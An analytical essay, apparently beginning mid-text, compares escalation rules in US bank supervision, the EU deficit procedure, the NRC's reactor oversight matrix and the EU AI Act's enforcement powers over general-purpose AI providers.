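Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which a bank is free to ignore. They are not allowed to track whether the bank responds, or to turn an observation into a concern merely because the bank keeps declining to act. The FDIC's 2023 policy had told examiners to consider escalating recommendations that banks left uncorrected.

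The agencies want examiners and bank managers to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of policies, procedures and paperwork. Supporters of the rule complained that a large share of concerns had little to do with a bank's finances, and that examiners were making policy in private, one bank at a time. SVB's record gives the agencies some support. Only 15 of its 68 concerns were about liquidity or risk management, and the others may have distracted managers and examiners from the most important weaknesses.

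Critics replied that supervision comes too late if it waits until harm is likely, and that the standard leaves out unlikely events that would do enormous damage. Some argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. The definition of financial harm covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and market risk, which are five of the six parts of the CAMELS rating. It omits management, which the FDIC had named as the root cause of Signature's failure. Examiners can still act on bad management, but only if they can connect it to one of the other five parts or to a risk to the fund.

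The agencies also argued that the new standard for concerns could have addressed the risks that caused SVB to fail, because examiners in 2022 could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates. This is probably right, but SVB's examiners had no trouble issuing concerns. They failed to follow up on them, and the rule does nothing to make examiners follow up. The rule also would not have covered SVB, because it does not apply to banks that the Federal Reserve supervises.

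The rule would have covered Signature. The agencies give a bank without proper arrangements for emergency funding as an example of a risk to the insurance fund, so examiners could probably still have raised their main concerns there. The rule is also stricter for larger and riskier banks, where a smaller harm counts as material.

The OCC expects to issue fewer concerns and estimates that its banks will save more than $100 million, apparently each year. At $100 million a year, the savings would take 25 years to match the FDIC's first estimate of the loss on Signature. Both agencies acknowledge that the rule could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure, but they consider this unlikely because examiners will focus more on the most important risks.

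Like an escalation rule, the 2026 rule limits examiners' discretion, but it restricts only their freedom to act. The 1991 law and the FDIC's 2023 policy made it harder to wait by requiring written reasons for doing so. The 2026 rule requires examiners to justify each concern or order with "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the agencies expect those explanations to help banks decide whether to appeal. The rule does not require examiners to explain doing nothing about a concern that a bank has ignored.

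## The EU's deficit rules: preset penalties against large member states

The Stability and Growth Pact, which European governments adopted in 1997, is an escalation rule for whole countries. It limits how much members of the European Union (EU) may borrow and provides for fines against those that use the euro. American regulators mostly used the 1991 law against small banks, but the Pact applies to France and Germany, whose ministers vote on whether to enforce it.

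Countries that share a currency have reason to watch each other's budgets, because one government's heavy borrowing can raise interest rates for the others or force them to rescue it. In 1995, Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed a pact with automatic fines. Other governments wanted politicians to make the final decision, and the final version required a vote on the important steps.

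### The trigger and the steps

The trigger is a government deficit above 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Two French budget officials, Guy Abeille and Roland de Villepin, came up with the number in 1981, with little basis in economic theory, when their superiors wanted a simple ceiling for François Mitterrand's new government. The EU also limits government debt to 60 percent of GDP.

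A country whose deficit exceeds 3 percent of GDP enters the excessive deficit procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes each decision, and the Council, where national ministers sit, votes on it.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Report on the deficit | Commission |
| Finding that the deficit is excessive, with a deadline to correct it | Council |
| Finding that the country has taken no effective action | Council |
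| Formal notice to take specific measures | Ministers of euro countries |
| Deposit, then fine (euro countries only) | Ministers of euro countries |

Under the original rules, the deposit was 0.2 percent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3 percent, up to 0.5 percent a year. A deficit of 4 percent would have cost 0.3 percent of GDP, or about €4.8 billion for an economy the size of France's in 2003. If the deficit was still excessive two years later, the deposit became a fine.

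### The suspension of November 2003

Germany and France went over the limit in 2002. The Council opened procedures against Germany in January 2003 and France in June, and told both to get back under 3 percent by 2004. By autumn it was clear that neither would. The Commission asked ministers to find that the two had done too little and to give them formal notice, though it offered them an extra year to comply.

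Ministers voted on 25 November. Only euro countries could vote on the formal notice, and the accused country could not vote on its own case, though France and Germany voted on each other's. The twelve euro countries had 70 votes between them, with more for larger countries. Excluding France left 60 votes in its case, and the notice needed two-thirds of them, or 40. Germany and Italy had 10 each, so they could block it with any third country, even Luxembourg with its 2 votes.

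The notices failed, and ministers instead adopted conclusions that held both procedures "in abeyance", pausing them without closing them, and accepted the two governments' promises to correct their deficits by 2005. Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland voted against the conclusions.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the conclusions. It held that ministers could not depart from the procedure or change their earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But the Court refused to rule on the complaint that ministers had failed to approve the notices, because a proposal that gets too few votes produces no decision to annul. Ministers could still spare a large country by not approving the Commission's proposals, as long as they didn't adopt a text granting the reprieve.

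In 2005 governments softened the Pact. A country could now claim an exemption for any year in which its economy shrank. Previously, the economy normally had to shrink by at least 2 percent. Ministers could also extend deadlines if the economy unexpectedly worsened, and they had to consider a wider range of mitigating factors. Some of these changes made economic sense, but France and Germany, which had just broken the rule, had pushed for them.

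### Reverse majority voting

In October 2009 a new Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP. After the debt crisis that followed, governments wanted a stricter Pact. Under a reform in force since December 2011, a euro country that takes no effective action faces a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission proposes the fine, which takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority is a large majority that gives more weight to bigger countries.

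The table uses the 2003 vote weights to show what this changes. It assumes that the Commission has proposed a penalty for France and that all 60 votes are cast.

| Votes against the penalty | Ordinary vote (40 needed to approve) | Reverse vote (40 needed to reject) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Penalty applies | Penalty applies |
| 21 to 39 | No penalty | Penalty applies |
| 40 to 60 | No penalty | No penalty |

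Germany, Italy and Luxembourg had 22 votes, enough to block a proposal in an ordinary vote but 18 short of what they would need to block one in a reverse vote. Abstentions also count against the penalty in an ordinary vote but in its favour in a reverse vote.

Even so, the reform might not have changed the result in 2003. In France's case, four countries with 20 votes opposed the suspension and the others backed it with 40, exactly enough to reject a penalty under reverse voting. Some governments that backed the suspension might have hesitated to reject a fine in public. But many of them had deficit worries of their own, and reverse voting does little to secure penalties when most governments want leniency.

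Reverse voting also applies only to the financial penalties. The treaty still requires an ordinary majority to find that a country has taken no effective action, and the country cannot be fined without that finding. In the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro governments promised to support the Commission's proposals on each other's deficits unless a qualified majority opposed them. That leaves most of the remaining discretion with the Commission, which can decline to propose anything.

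### Spain and Portugal, 2016

Spain and Portugal were the first countries to face the new fine. Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent when it was supposed to be below 3. The Commission put off its verdict in May 2016, a few weeks before a Spanish election, and delivered it in July. On 12 July ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action. The fine for Spain could have been about €2 billion.

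The 2011 rules allowed the Commission to propose a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both countries sent requests. On 27 July the Commission proposed fines of zero, and the Council let the proposal stand in August.

Reverse voting protected a proposed fine of zero just as it would have protected one of €2 billion, because ministers who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the proposal. The reform had made leniency harder for ministers, but it did not change the Commission's own incentives, which in the commitment game decide whether a threat is believable. Changing the default does not bind anyone if the body that declares the breach or sets the fine keeps its discretion. The American bank law came closer to binding officials because its 90-day deadline starts without a vote.

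The Commission treated France even more gently. France was in the procedure from 2009 to 2018, and the Council, on the Commission's advice, moved its deadline from 2012 to 2013, then to 2015, then to 2017. In May 2016, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked about the leniency and answered, "because it is France".

The EU has imposed a different fine created by the same 2011 reform. In 2015 the Council fined Spain nearly €19 million because officials had misreported the finances of the Valencia region. False figures are easier to punish than deficits, perhaps because no finance minister wants to defend them and few expect to need leniency for the same offence.

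### The case for leniency

Fining a government for its deficit can make the deficit larger. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have raised Portugal's deficit from 4.4 to 4.6 percent of GDP, unless the government cut spending or raised taxes to pay for it. Either would have slowed an economy that was barely recovering. In Spain, about one worker in five was unemployed in 2016.

Later events also support the Commission's position. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 percent of GDP in 2016, and Spain's fell below 3 percent in 2018. Germany and France had left the procedure by mid-2007. Much of the improvement came from economic growth, so the recoveries don't prove that leniency was right, but they make it hard to argue that fines were necessary in these cases.

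The Pact may also influence budgets before anyone mentions a fine. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found that the limit led more countries to run deficits near 3 percent and fewer to run very large deficits or large surpluses. The drop in large surpluses suggests that some governments treated the ceiling as a target. In *Fiscal Discipline in EMU?* (2020), Jasper de Jong and Niels Gilbert of the Dutch central bank found that governments already in the procedure made larger cuts when the Council had asked for them.

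Compliance is still poor. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, has tracked it since 1998 and finds that countries met the EU's fiscal rules in about half of all cases. France and Italy are among the worst performers. Together, these studies suggest that the Pact has some effect on governments that care about their reputation or borrowing costs, and much less on large ones that expect a reprieve.

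### France and Bulgaria in 2026

A 2024 reform kept the 3 percent trigger but changed how the Commission judges a country's response. Each government now agrees with the Council on a limit for the growth of net expenditure, which is roughly its spending minus interest payments and revenue from new taxes. The limit covers four years, or up to seven if the government promises reforms and investment. The maximum fine is now 0.02 percent of GDP, much smaller than before. The Council can impose another fine every six months until the country acts, according to *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (李 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

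The Council opened a new deficit procedure against France in July 2024. By November 2026 ten countries were in the procedure, and the Commission had put eight of the cases on hold, including those of France, Italy and Belgium, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). It proposed to step up only the cases against Bulgaria and Hungary. Of the two, only Bulgaria faces a fine, because Hungary does not use the euro.

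| Forecasts for 2026 | Bulgaria | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit, % of GDP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Government debt, % of GDP | 33 | over 119 | over 111 |
| Growth in net expenditure, % | 10.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Agreed limit on that growth, % | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The Bulgarian figures come from EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry*, and the French and Belgian deficits and debts from Demokraatti's *Komissio kovistelee Ranskaa Belgiaa velasta ja alijäämistä* (2026). France's spending growth, as the Commission saw it in the spring, comes from Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*, and Belgium's from The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026).

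Bulgaria's case is clearly worse than France's on the test that governments agreed in 2024. Bulgaria exceeded its spending limit by 2.3 percent of GDP, even after an allowance for defence, while France was slightly over its own limit. France has a larger deficit and more than three times the debt, but this does not prove favouritism.

The Commission and the Council made the more important decision earlier, when they accepted France's limit. France plans to reduce its deficit to 2.8 percent of GDP in 2029, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils its assessment of medium term fiscal structural plans*. The Commission forecasts a deficit of 5.7 percent for 2028 if policies do not change, so France would have to cut almost three points in a single year. A country can comply with its path for years while its deficit stays far above the trigger. The Commission also judged France's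 draft budget for 2027 compliant, although the National Assembly had unanimously rejected it, as B.T.'s *Frankrig og Belgien undgår igen EU-krav trods store underskud og gæld* (2026) reports.

An escape clause for military spending gives governments further room. Belgium's net expenditure will probably grow faster than its limit in 2027, but the clause covers the excess. Germany avoided a procedure in the autumn of 2025 because the part of its deficit above 3 percent was attributed entirely to military spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process*. In June 2026 the Commission identified five countries outside the procedure that had exceeded 3 percent or planned to, but it proposed a new case only against Bulgaria. The others were Germany, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia, according to The Brussels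 Times' *EU flags Bulgaria's budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*. Germany escaped again in November because of an exemption, according to a report by the Ukrainian agency УНН, *ЄС пригрозив Німеччині та Франції санкціями через надмірний дефіцит бюджету*.

Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, told reporters that his country is the first to face a fine because the old fines were more than ten times larger, so high that nobody ever imposed them (The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026)). He has an interest in presenting the case as a matter of procedure, but his argument is sound. A smaller penalty is easier for officials to impose, which makes the threat more believable, but it also deters less. Bulgaria's fine would be about €23 million. Even if the Council repeated it every six months, the total would take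 four and a half years to reach the single fine of 0.2 percent of GDP that Spain and Portugal avoided.

Bulgaria's prime minister has called the fine "symbolic". The finding of no effective action may hurt the country more, because it can also lead the EU to suspend some of its funding, though Radev insists that this will not happen. Finance ministers are due to consider the case on 11 December 2026. If they approve the fine, Bulgaria, a small state that joined the euro in January, will be the first country to pay one for its deficit.

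## US nuclear plants: escalation set by graded safety findings

Regulators can take deficits and capital ratios from accounts that governments and banks already keep, but they have to assess how serious a broken valve in a nuclear plant is before they can use it as a trigger. Since April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded safety problems by colour under its Reactor Oversight Process and tied its response to the colours.

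The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* by the NRC's executive director (King, 2026). It rated each reactor about once every two years, and a bad rating could put a plant on a watch list but led to little else. Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC.

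### How a fault gets its colour

Plant owners send the NRC nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter, including the number of unplanned shutdowns, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). The NRC's inspectors add findings, which are faults that the plant should have prevented. Each finding is graded green for very low safety significance, white for low, yellow for moderate or red for high.

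For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, the colour depends on how much they raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

Suppose inspectors find a broken backup pump that would raise the chance of core damage by 3 in 100,000 if it stayed broken for a year. The pump last passed a test 180 days ago, and nobody knows when it failed. If it failed just after the test, the increase is 3 × 180/365, or about 1.5 in 100,000, which is a yellow finding. If the NRC assumes it failed halfway through the period, the increase is about 0.7 in 100,000, which is a white finding.

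Owners therefore have a reason to argue about assumptions, and they can appeal a grade. But the finding counts against the plant while the appeal is pending, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). It also counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors first presented it, even if the final grade comes months later, so a long dispute doesn't give the plant a cleaner record.

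### The Action Matrix

The Action Matrix places each plant in one of five columns based on the colours, and each column has its own set of responses. The table shows the version in force since May 2026.

| Column | Trigger | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green, apart from white findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other white result | An extra inspection of how the plant analysed and fixed the problem |
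| 3 | One yellow result | A broader extra inspection and a meeting with the head of the regional office |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | The most extensive inspection, a letter recording the owner's commitments, and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners, normally within six months |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can run the plant safely | A shutdown order |

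Plants cannot leave a column just by waiting. A plant in Column 2 or 3 has to pass the extra inspection, and a plant in Column 4 also has to meet the commitments in the letter, even if no finding is still open. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had no comparable rule for the concerns they left open.

The matrix constrains the NRC most in its middle columns and least in Column 5, the most serious. In Column 4 the NRC must issue the letter but only has to consider stronger steps, such as a shutdown order. In Column 5 it must order a shutdown once it judges a plant's performance unacceptable, but that judgement is left to the NRC, with no numerical trigger. American bank law, by contrast, sets its firmest numerical trigger at the point of closure.

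### Browns Ferry

In September 2010 the NRC's executive director let all three reactors at Browns Ferry, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant in Alabama, stay in Column 3 for the last quarter of the year, although the rules pointed to Column 4. The NRC's regional office had too much work to finish the required inspection in time, the site was busy, and staff had at first misread the rule. A shortage of inspectors held back escalation here, as the empty insurance fund did in the thrift crisis.

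That October, operators found that a valve in one of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems had failed. The NRC graded the finding red in May 2011 and counted it from the last quarter of 2010, so Unit 1 went into Column 4 for the same quarter in which the director had spared it.

Unit 1 was still in Column 4 in February 2013, according to the NRC's status list, which showed the most extensive inspection for it. By early 2017 it was in Column 2 because of a less serious finding, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC allowed the reactor to run while it was in Column 4.

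More than two years is a long time to correct a serious problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) concluded that the process was not getting plants to improve quickly enough, noting that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous decade in what it called the NRC's "penalty box". But a long stay can also mean that the NRC refused to let a plant out early. According to the NRC's manual, real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters.

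### Departures from the matrix

Only the executive director can approve a departure from the matrix. A regional office that wants one must write down what the matrix requires, what the office proposes instead, and why. The director must inform the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the signed memo. Staff must then consider whether the rule needs changing.

The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 departures from the matrix between 2002 and 2015, and none from then until its last update in March 2021. Seventeen increased or extended oversight, and six reduced or delayed it. The NRC used four of the seventeen to keep a closer watch on contaminated groundwater and faulty alert systems at Indian Point, near New York City.

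| Year | Plant | Required response | What the NRC did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Oconee | Column 4 | Column 3 | Not public |
| 2005 | Point Beach | Extra inspection for a white finding | No separate inspection | Inspectors had already examined the problem |
| 2006 | Waterford | Column 4 | Column 1 | The risk was really green, despite a red and a yellow indicator |
| 2010 | Browns Ferry | Column 4 | Column 3 for one quarter | Inspectors' workload |
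| 2013 | Perry | Column 4 | Column 3 | Trouble in only one area |
| 2015 | Monticello | Column 4 | Column 2 | Earlier problem fixed, no sign of wider decline |

The NRC has mostly used this escape clause to be stricter, whereas the European deficit rules would lead one to expect leniency. But five of the six lenient departures spared a plant the Column 4 response, which is the most expensive for both the NRC and the plant. Perry's is the hardest to defend, because the plant had just failed its Column 3 inspection, which under the rules was supposed to move it to Column 4.

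The NRC can leave some findings out of the matrix without counting this as a departure. If a plant's voluntary review turns up an old design error, a regional division director can exclude the finding. The NRC still publishes the finding's colour, but the executive director does not have to sign off on the exclusion.

### Disputes over grading

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) found that the NRC relies on its staff's professional judgement to carry out the process, and that results differed widely by region. From 2000 to 2012, inspectors recorded 152.6 violations per reactor in the West and 57.1 in the Southeast, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Finds Inconsistency in U.S. Nuclear Plants' Safety* (2013). The gap was in lower-level violations, which do not move a plant between columns. CBS News reported that NRC staff suggested several causes, including differences in reactor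 age.

The NRC later gave inspectors common training, and the regions' numbers moved closer together. This suggests that part of the gap came from differences between inspectors rather than between plants. King still calls the test for whether a problem is serious enough to record "susceptible to subjective interpretations".

It is harder to tell whether the NRC grades close cases down. The average number of findings above green was about 70 percent lower after 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. Most of that drop is probably real, though leniency would also lower the number. Automatic and emergency shutdowns, which need no grading, fell by about half between the early years of the process and the 2020s, and events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. The NRC acknowledges that new thresholds for security findings account for some of the drop in findings.

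The graded findings also tend to come late. King's predecessor, Gavrilas (2025), reports in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that the NRC reviewed 84 findings above green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent of them came to light through equipment failures, follow-up of events, or inspectors' reviews of how plants handled known problems.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC warned plants about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lids of reactor vessels. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

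In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost of an early shutdown to FirstEnergy had influenced the agency. He also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting, although the law let them act if they merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism.

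The matrix did not help, because Davis-Besse had a good record under it. The colours apply only to faults that have already been found, and in 2001 the NRC was deciding whether to make the owner look for them. The NRC had set a date for the inspection but no consequence for missing it. If it had announced in August that any high-risk plant not inspected by 31 December must shut down, staff would have needed an exception to allow the delay.

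Afterwards the NRC was much stricter. It graded the failure red, kept the plant under a special process for about three years, and used departures from the matrix to continue extra oversight until mid-2007.

### Access, grading and records

Colour triggers depend on inspectors having routine access to plants. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, so it can look at a pump without needing a suspicion or a court order. This access is useful only if inspectors check the most important parts themselves. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, but the agency relied on the owner's account of the lid's condition. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

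The grading method has to be set before a fault occurs. Owners and the NRC can disagree about how long a pump was broken, but both know in advance that an increase of more than one in 100,000 in the annual risk of core damage is graded at least yellow. They are left arguing over a few assumptions that outsiders can examine. The method works because engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. It is weaker for staff behaviour and management, where no such calculation exists.

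A public record of exceptions lets outsiders check whether officials use them mostly to be lenient, and at which step. American bank examiners leave no comparable record when they accept a bank's optimistic view of its loans.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In January 2026 the commissioners decided that white findings that a plant identified itself would no longer count in the matrix, and that several white results together would no longer put a plant in Column 3 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

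The second change was the last of several steps that loosened the rule. The table shows where the same results would have put a plant under successive versions.

| Open results, all in one area of safety | Before December 2015 | From then to early 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white finding identified by the plant | Column 2 | Column 2 | Column 1 |
| Two white results of the same type | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 2 |
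| Three white results | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| One yellow result | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| One red result | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 4 |

Gavrilas argued that each white finding deserves its own modest response, and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015, when the NRC made that harder. Since 2023, white findings have also been able to leave the matrix as soon as the plant passes its extra inspection, instead of staying for at least a year. Gavrilas conceded that some plants might remain in Column 2 longer than they should.

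Two of the five commissioners voted against this change. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* said the lack of cases might mean that the rule was working. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature because other revisions would alter how many white findings there were to count.

In March 2026 the commissioners approved cuts to routine inspections. Together with earlier changes and cuts to security inspections, these reduce inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. Teams will carry out engineering inspections every three years instead of annually, according to Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their own security, with the NRC observing.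 Plants will keep their two resident inspectors.

The argument for cutting inspection hours is that plants have become safer. RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category in 2025. But the improvement came while inspection hours fell only slightly, from 2,165 in 2000 to 2,012, so it cannot show how plants will perform with far fewer.

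Inspectors will also record fewer minor problems, because the commissioners raised the threshold for writing them up. The NRC uses those records as an early warning. If a plant has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve how it handles known problems, the NRC notes a "theme". An NRC review found that plants with themes were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year. The commissioners told staff in January to reconsider the theme thresholds, but the May manual still uses 20 and 12.

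The commissioners ordered a review of the combined effects, which staff aim to finish in December 2028. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman questioning whether the agency had adequately evaluated those effects before acting. Staff may increase inspections again if they observe "a significant decline in safety performance", but the commissioners did not define how large a decline counts as significant.

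## The EU AI Act: powers the Commission may use but need not

The NRC's matrix lists what must follow a red finding. The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives officials strong powers over the developers of advanced AI but rarely specifies when they must use them. The relevant part covers providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. These providers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office.

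National governments do not vote on these cases, so ministers cannot shield a company as they shielded France and Germany in 2003. The Commission decides, and in 2016 it chose to propose fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

### What the enforcement articles say

Most of these powers are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines) of the Act.

| Article | What officials may do | Conditions |
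|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include its source code | The information they have is insufficient, or they are investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request steps to comply or to reduce a risk; request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate"; steps to reduce a risk also need a serious concern that an evaluation has backed up |
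| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules on purpose or through negligence |

These articles often use "shall", but mostly to impose duties on the provider or to protect it. A provider shall supply the information that the Commission requests. The Commission shall state the legal basis of its request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Before it fines a provider, it shall share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

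If a provider misses the deadline for a request, the Commission may fine it, send a reminder, open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue", or do nothing. The four articles do not require it to give reasons for choosing the mildest of these. By contrast, an American regulator that leaves a critically undercapitalized bank open must justify that decision in writing every 90 days.

Where the articles set an order of steps, they mostly slow officials down. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient, and it must first consult the Board, a body of national representatives. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation. It could move faster in an emergency, but nothing obliges it to. An evaluation that investigates a systemic risk does not have to wait for an information request, and the only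 condition for restricting or recalling a model is that doing so is "necessary and appropriate".

A provider whose model poses a systemic risk can also offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. That decision is legally binding, so it is stronger than the memorandum that one American bank ignored in GAO's 1991 study. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to treat it as a breach of another duty under the Act.

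For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying that, its expected loss is €60 million, or 0.3 percent of turnover. Losing the European market could cost more. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, a ban would cost it about €330 million in sales a month, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine within two months. A ban would also cut off every European business that relies on the model, so officials would find it much harder to impose than a fine.

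### The threshold that works automatically

One part of the Act takes effect without a decision by any official. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would get there in about 29 days:

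10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission "shall reject" the argument if it lacks substance. This is one of the few places where the Act requires the Commission to decide against a company.

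This trigger is as clear as a capital ratio, but a company that trains a model above 10^25 operations has done nothing wrong, whereas a bank whose capital falls below 2 percent of its assets is in trouble. The threshold works more like a rule that puts large banks under closer supervision. If a provider crosses it and then ignores its duties, every further step by the Commission is again optional. Even when the Commission learns of a model that a provider has failed to report, it "may decide" to designate the model as one with systemic risk.

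The Act also tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. This is sensible, since better algorithms need less computation for the same result. It also lets the enforcer decide how many companies the trigger covers, much as American bank regulators set most of the capital levels that trigger action against banks after 1991.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

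Congress relied on inspectors general to expose leniency after a bank failed, whereas the AI Act has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that can warn regulators beforehand. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules, an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 experts if every seat is filled.

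The Commission then "may" use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the Board. It does not have to answer the panel.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, sets a stricter rule for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office now supervises most of these systems. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that one of them breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

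So the AI Office must explain itself to a national authority that complains about a chatbot, but does not have to explain itself to 31 experts who raise an alert about the model behind it. The rule for AI systems such as chatbots resembles the FDIC's 2023 policy, which required examiners to escalate or explain, though the AI Office sends its reasons only to the authority that complained and does not have to publish them. Lawmakers evidently thought an enforcer could work under such a duty.

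The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and the prospect of self-improving AI. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the providers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to meet them in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

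Providers that sign the code gain some advantages. According to EUbusiness, when the Commission announced the rules in 2025, it promised to work closely with providers during the first year, especially signatories. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

But the Digital Omnibus describes the code as having "limited legal effect". Signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act, and a company that breaks a promise in the code has not automatically broken the law. The code therefore gives the AI Office detailed standards for judging conduct, as the colours do for the NRC, but no set response when a company falls short.

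### The record since August 2026

In the year before its powers began, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. An official said in March that some smaller providers were forthcoming, but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including a summary of their training data that the law already required (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

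Access to models also depended on the companies. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models for cybersecurity, The Decoder reported. Anthropic, another American developer, faced pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. It declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that once the AI Office had its powers, it would secure access "if needed", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 10 September the cybersecurity agency was testing a Mythos model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The prospect of compulsion may have helped to secure this access, but both companies also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the EU.

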